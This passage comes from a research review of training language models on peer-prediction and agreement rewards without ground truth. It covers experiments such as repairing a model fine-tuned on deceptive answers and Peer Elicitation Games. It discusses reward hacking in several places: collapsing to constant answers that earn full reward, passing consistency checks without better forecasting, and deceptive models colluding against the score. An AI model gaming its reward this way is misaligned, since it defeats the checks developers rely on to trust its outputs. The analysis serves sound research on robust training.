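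Paleka and colleagues call these runs preliminary. They suggest training a model directly for consistency, for example on the adjusted forecasts, but warn that it could learn to do well on the checks without forecasting better. One could choose the checks at random or have a second model look for questions on which the first is likely to be inconsistent. Either would make the checks hard to pass without a coherent view of the world, though that view could still be inaccurate.

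### From mathematics answers to probabilities

In all of these experiments, there was a way to raise the score without being right, such as repeating a common answer, writing easier tasks or averaging two forecasts with the same error. Most of the trained models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model's majority answers are correct more often before training, so voting should help it more and harm it less.

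In some ways, mathematics suits majority voting better than any other subject. A problem has many possible wrong answers, so independent mistakes rarely coincide, whereas a yes-or-no forecast has only one possible wrong answer. Outside tools can also check a calculation, but no calculation can settle a question such as what caused the COVID-19 pandemic. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next, and uses outside tools to correct the vote.

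The most important difference is that certainty is the right goal for a mathematics problem but usually the wrong one for a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a model answers "yes" in 70% of its samples, which is a perfect forecast. Agreement training would push the share of "yes" to 100%, raising the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.30. A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of the event, would have an error of 0.25. The trained model would therefore do worse than an uninformed forecast, even though its majority answer was the more likely one. On a mathematics problem, the same move from 70% to 100% would improve accuracy if the majority answer was correct.

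Asking the model to state a probability as a number avoids this problem, but the vote would still discard information. If four samples say 60%, three say 70% and three say 80%, the most common answer is 60% but the average is 69%. Du and colleagues criticize majority voting in general for reducing a distribution of answers to a single label in this way. A model would also earn the full reward by answering 50% to every forecasting question, just as it would by answering 0 to every science question.

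A developer could notice that kind of collapse without ground truth, because the model gives the same answer to unrelated questions. A model that has settled on a different wrong answer to each question is much harder to notice, because its answers look varied and confident. The developer would need questions with known outcomes to find out that the answers are wrong.

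## Do scores with truthfulness guarantees hold up better under training?

None of the rewards in the previous section had a truthfulness guarantee, so those experiments don't show whether a guarantee would have prevented the failures. Researchers have also used scores with such a guarantee, and language models' answers became more accurate when changed based on those scores. But the models in those experiments could learn from other models' answers, and plain agreement with other models has also produced gains, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the guarantee.

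### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to repair it with their peer prediction score. The score rewards an answer for helping an expert model predict other participants' answers. For the repair, they had four copies of the original model answer questions and instructed one of them to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters.

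For each question, they paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs using *direct preference optimization*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on pairs chosen by a judge model that rated each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

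Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score withstands optimization, but the optimization was mild. They fixed the pairs in advance, so the score was never applied to new answers that the model produced during training. The model could only move towards some of the four copies' answers and away from others, and three of the copies were honest. This would help as long as the score ranked the deceptive answer last more often than first. In the previous section, by contrast, a model that kept producing new answers arrived at 0, which earned the full reward on every science question.

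The comparison with a judge doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee either. The judge was given one answer at a time, while the peer prediction score used answers from four models far larger than the expert. A fairer comparison would be with training on plain agreement among the same four answers. Qiu and colleagues did compare their score with one based on consistency for grading finished answers. Peer prediction correlated better with correctness when the expert was one of the three smallest models, and worse when it was one of the three largest.

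Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score only measures similarity to a mostly honest group, using participants from different model families, with as many deceptive models as honest ones. Weak experts could still tell the two kinds apart. But in the experiment described earlier, which used copies of one model, the score could favour deception once half of the group was deceptive. They acknowledge that their theorems cover a participant who lies alone, not participants who collude, and they call their results on collusion initial.

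### Respondents with different beliefs

The basic guarantee for this score assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, which is clearly not true of a model with 135 million parameters and one with 8 billion. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem assumes instead that everyone's beliefs are independent draws from one population. The score averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, so a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs is unlikely to work on a large and varied group.

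The theorem shows that, with enough participants and experts, there is a high probability that no one can expect to gain more than a small amount *ε* by lying. The earlier example with four possible answers required about 720 participants and 720 experts.

The training experiment used free-form answers, so the number of possible answers was very large. Qiu and colleagues give all strings of fewer than 1,024 ASCII characters as one example of an answer set. For that set, with the other values unchanged, the theorem requires about 795,000 participants and the same number of experts, but the experiment had four participants and one expert.

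The true requirement may be even higher, because a step in the published proof has *ε*² where the theorem has *ε*. The *ε*² seems more plausible, since halving a sampling error usually takes four times as many samples. With *ε*², the example with four possible answers would need about 8,300 of each. A small group may still work, but the theorem can't explain why this one did.

### Peer Elicitation Games

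*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a score with the strongest grade of guarantee without training any model's weights. A generator model answers questions, and three discriminator models label each answer right or wrong. Each discriminator's reward depends on how its labels compare with the others'.

The reward is the determinant-based score that gave every simulated student zero in Burrell and Schoenebeck's study. It suits this task better because this task has two labels instead of 11 grades. For each pair of discriminators, the method splits the questions into two sets, makes a table of label counts for each set, and multiplies the two tables' determinants. The determinant of a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*.

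Suppose a set contains two right and two wrong answers. The determinant is 4 if both discriminators label all four correctly, 2 if one of them mislabels one answer, and 0 if either labels every answer "right".

After each round, an algorithm shifts each discriminator's label probabilities in the direction that would raise its score. The experiments used batches of eight questions and ten rounds. The majority's verdict then serves as feedback for the generator.

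Chen and colleagues prove a limit on each discriminator's *regret*, its total shortfall against the best fixed policy. After *T* rounds, regret is at most proportional to √*T*, so the limit on the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√*T* and after ten rounds is still about a third of its value after one. The proof assumes that the policies stay close to honest reporting, where the score has a convenient shape.

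According to a further theorem, the discriminators converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium. This can hold only under a similar restriction, because there is otherwise another equilibrium in which all three discriminators label everything "right". Every determinant is then zero, and no discriminator can change that alone.

The table compares the majority's accuracy with that of the best discriminator before the game. It also includes an earlier game, based on work by Jacob and others, that rewards a generator and a discriminator for agreeing. ARC is a set of school science questions.

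| Test | Best discriminator alone | Agreement game | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 77.5% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 59.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 16.5% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are large. On GPQA, which normally has four options per question, even the best result is below the 25% expected from guessing.

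Honest reporting alone can't explain these gains. On ARC-Challenge, the discriminators started at 57%, 60% and 83% accuracy and all ended at 85% or 86%. If the weakest had honestly reported its original judgements, it would have stayed at 57%. The algorithm changed that discriminator's label for each answer based on the others' judgements of the same answer. Chen and colleagues describe the models as learning from their peers' confident signals. The truthfulness proof doesn't cover this kind of learning, because it assumes that each respondent reports from its own evidence and uses the same strategy on every question.

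Pooling judgements can improve answers only if the models make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues argue that the reports are independent given the truth because the models run separately, but such models can still share misconceptions. Here, the generator and two of the three discriminators were Qwen models or were built on one. The comparison with the agreement game doesn't settle the matter, because in that game a generator and one discriminator influence each other, whereas the new game connects three different models.

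### Learning rules that reach honesty

A regret guarantee alone also does little to ensure honesty. As described earlier, Feng and colleagues proved that two agents can have no regret and still ignore their evidence. Their positive result covers the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme, with agents who choose between reporting honestly, reporting the reverse and giving one of two constant answers, based on what each strategy would have earned so far.

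The result covers several standard learning rules. *Multiplicative weights* chooses each strategy with probability proportional to *e*^(*βR*), where *R* is the strategy's total reward and *β* is a constant. *Follow the perturbed leader* adds random noise to the totals and picks the strategy with the highest noisy total. The result also covers the replicator equation from the earlier analysis of agreement training.

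In Shnayder and colleagues' example, honest reporting earns an average of 0.195 points per round if the other agent is honest. After 20 such rounds, honest reporting has an expected total of 3.9 points, while the totals for constant answers stay near zero. Multiplicative weights with *β* = 1 would then choose honest reporting about 96% of the time.

The same process can reinforce reversed answers. If neither agent starts with a preference, the two are about as likely to settle on reversal as on honesty, because the learning rules treat the strategies alike and the scheme rewards both equally. A language model that mostly reports what it knows would start closer to honesty, so the result is more encouraging for such a model than for one that isn't already honest.

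Feng and colleagues had to add a condition to the theorem after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the version published in 2022. The condition requires the chance of choosing any other strategy to shrink fast enough as the best strategy's lead grows. Without it, the probability of choosing honesty or reversal in a given round still approaches 1, but occasional lapses might never stop. Feng and colleagues leave evidence with more than two possible signals as an open problem.

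### Agreement with other models

Liu tested a reward that has no truthfulness guarantee but uses outside peers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school-level problems from GSM8K. For each problem, Liu kept up to two solutions whose answer matched a target, and fine-tuned the model on them. The target was the majority answer of the model's own samples, the consensus of three models from other families, or the true answer. Liu repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model without instruction training. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

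| Target | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Other models' consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

For the smaller model, training on agreement with outside peers produced most of the MATH-500 gain that training on true answers did, while training on agreement with itself produced much less. This advantage disappeared with the larger model.

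Liu's explanation is that a weak model reinforces its own systematic errors, while a stronger model's majority answers are already good enough to learn from. The peers' strength could also explain the result. Two of the three peers were mathematics models with 7 billion parameters, so the smaller model may have gained by copying models that were better at mathematics. The larger model had less to learn from peers of its own size. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the peers' accuracy from the effect of their independence.

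The differences may also be due to chance, since Liu ran each version once. If two trained models differ in correctness on a fifth of the 500 problems, a gap of 3 points between them is 1.5 standard errors. Liu used only one round of selecting solutions and training on them, so the experiment can't show whether outside peers would prevent a collapse over hundreds of steps.

### What the guarantee and independence each correct

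A truthfulness guarantee can help in training when a peer's mistakes come from a bias towards one answer. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and a cautious peer calls every false statement false but recognizes only 40% of the true ones. A perfectly accurate model agrees with this peer on 70% of the statements, but a model that calls everything false agrees on 80%, so training on plain agreement leads to the useless model.

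The Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme takes the rate at which a model and its peer agree on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers to different questions match. The subtracted rate is 50% for the accurate model and 80% for the useless one, so their scores are 0.2 and 0. Under this scheme, the accurate model is the best response to the same peer. Liu and Guo used the scheme as the basis for a loss function for training with faulty labels.

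The guarantee doesn't help with a misconception that the model can learn. In the earlier example of a peer with a misconception about a fifth of the questions, an accurate model agrees with the peer on 76% of all questions, and a model with the same misconception agrees on 88%. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in both groups, the scheme subtracts 50% from each. The model with the misconception still scores higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.26 for the accurate model.

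Peers with different mistakes can correct a misconception, but current models are far from independent. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of repeated samples from one model, and 0.47 between those of models from different families. Liu also gives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers are the same, it reduces to the chance that all *M* models are wrong:

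∏ [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*), for *j* = 0 to *M* − 1.

Here, *a* is the models' average accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1. For four models with 80% accuracy, the formula gives a unanimous mistake rate of 11.2% at a correlation of 0.68 and 6.4% at 0.47, compared with 0.16% if errors were independent. Using models from different families would therefore remove almost half of the unanimous mistakes but leave 40 times as many as with independent errors.

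Liu found four real cases of such mistakes on GPQA. In one, all four models counted a particle's revolutions in an accelerator the same way and answered 2,500, while the answer key gives 3,536. A training reward based on their consensus would have taught the wrong method.

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the effect of the score from the effect of the peers, one could train the same model in four ways, using either plain agreement or the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme as the score, and either frozen copies of the model or equally accurate outside models as peers. If the outside models were more accurate than the copies, any gain from using them could simply reflect that difference.

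The model should write new answers throughout training, so that it can find unusual answers that score well. The questions should have known outcomes that only the researchers use. Some sets should have mostly "no" answers, where a guarantee ought to help, and others should contain common misconceptions, where outside peers ought to help. The Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme should do better with either kind of peer if the guarantee matters more than independence, and outside peers should do better with either score if independence matters more.

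The test needs more questions than MATH-500 contains. If two trained models differ in correctness on a fifth of the questions, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% probability takes about 1,740 questions. Each version also needs several runs, because results vary between training runs. A further comparison could let the peers learn as well, which is the situation the equilibrium theorems describe.

### Precautions in training

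Developers can freeze the peers during training so that the model and peers can't converge on an empty answer. The best evidence that this helps is Rahman and colleagues' finding that Qwen models tolerated mostly wrong labels as long as the labels stayed fixed. Qiu and colleagues also used frozen peers, as did Liu. But freezing the peers doesn't remove their misconceptions.

A second score, not used in training, can show whether an improvement is specific to the training score. Qiu and colleagues rescored their models with a different expert, which had 500 million parameters. Scores rose after peer prediction training and fell after training on deceptive answers, so the repaired model had learned more than the first expert's quirks. But both experts were small language models using the same method, so they may share weaknesses.

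Paleka and colleagues' attempt to make forecasts more consistent gives stronger support for using a second score. Consistency on the checks they had not used did not reliably improve, which correctly indicated that accuracy had not reliably improved either. A second score loses this value if developers use it to choose between checkpoints, because they are then optimizing it too.

Questions with known answers are the most direct protection, and developers can use them in the reward or only to monitor accuracy. For paid workers, researchers disagree about whether peer prediction adds anything to such checks. Xu and colleagues discuss a paper by Gao and others whose title includes the claim "peer prediction makes things worse." In its model, workers choose between high and low effort, and adding peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of answers one has to check. Xu and colleagues reply that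 this result depends on the model's assumptions, and they cite simulations in which effort varies continuously and workers already try fairly hard. In those simulations, peer prediction scores responded to effort about as well as checking 20% of the tasks did.

This debate is about motivating people, so it doesn't establish what share of known answers a model's training needs. For a question that never resolves, known answers to other questions help only if what the model learns from them carries over. A model might learn to be accurate on the kinds of questions that usually resolve and to agree with its peers on the rest. The questions with known answers should therefore resemble the unresolved ones in subject, wording and difficulty.

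Monitoring accuracy can take only a few hundred known answers. If two checkpoints differ in correctness on a tenth of the questions, about 310 questions with known answers give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall in accuracy. Liu likewise found that a few hundred labelled problems were enough to predict how accurate a panel's consensus would be. The labels had to come from the same domain, because both the models' accuracy and the correlation between their errors varied by domain.
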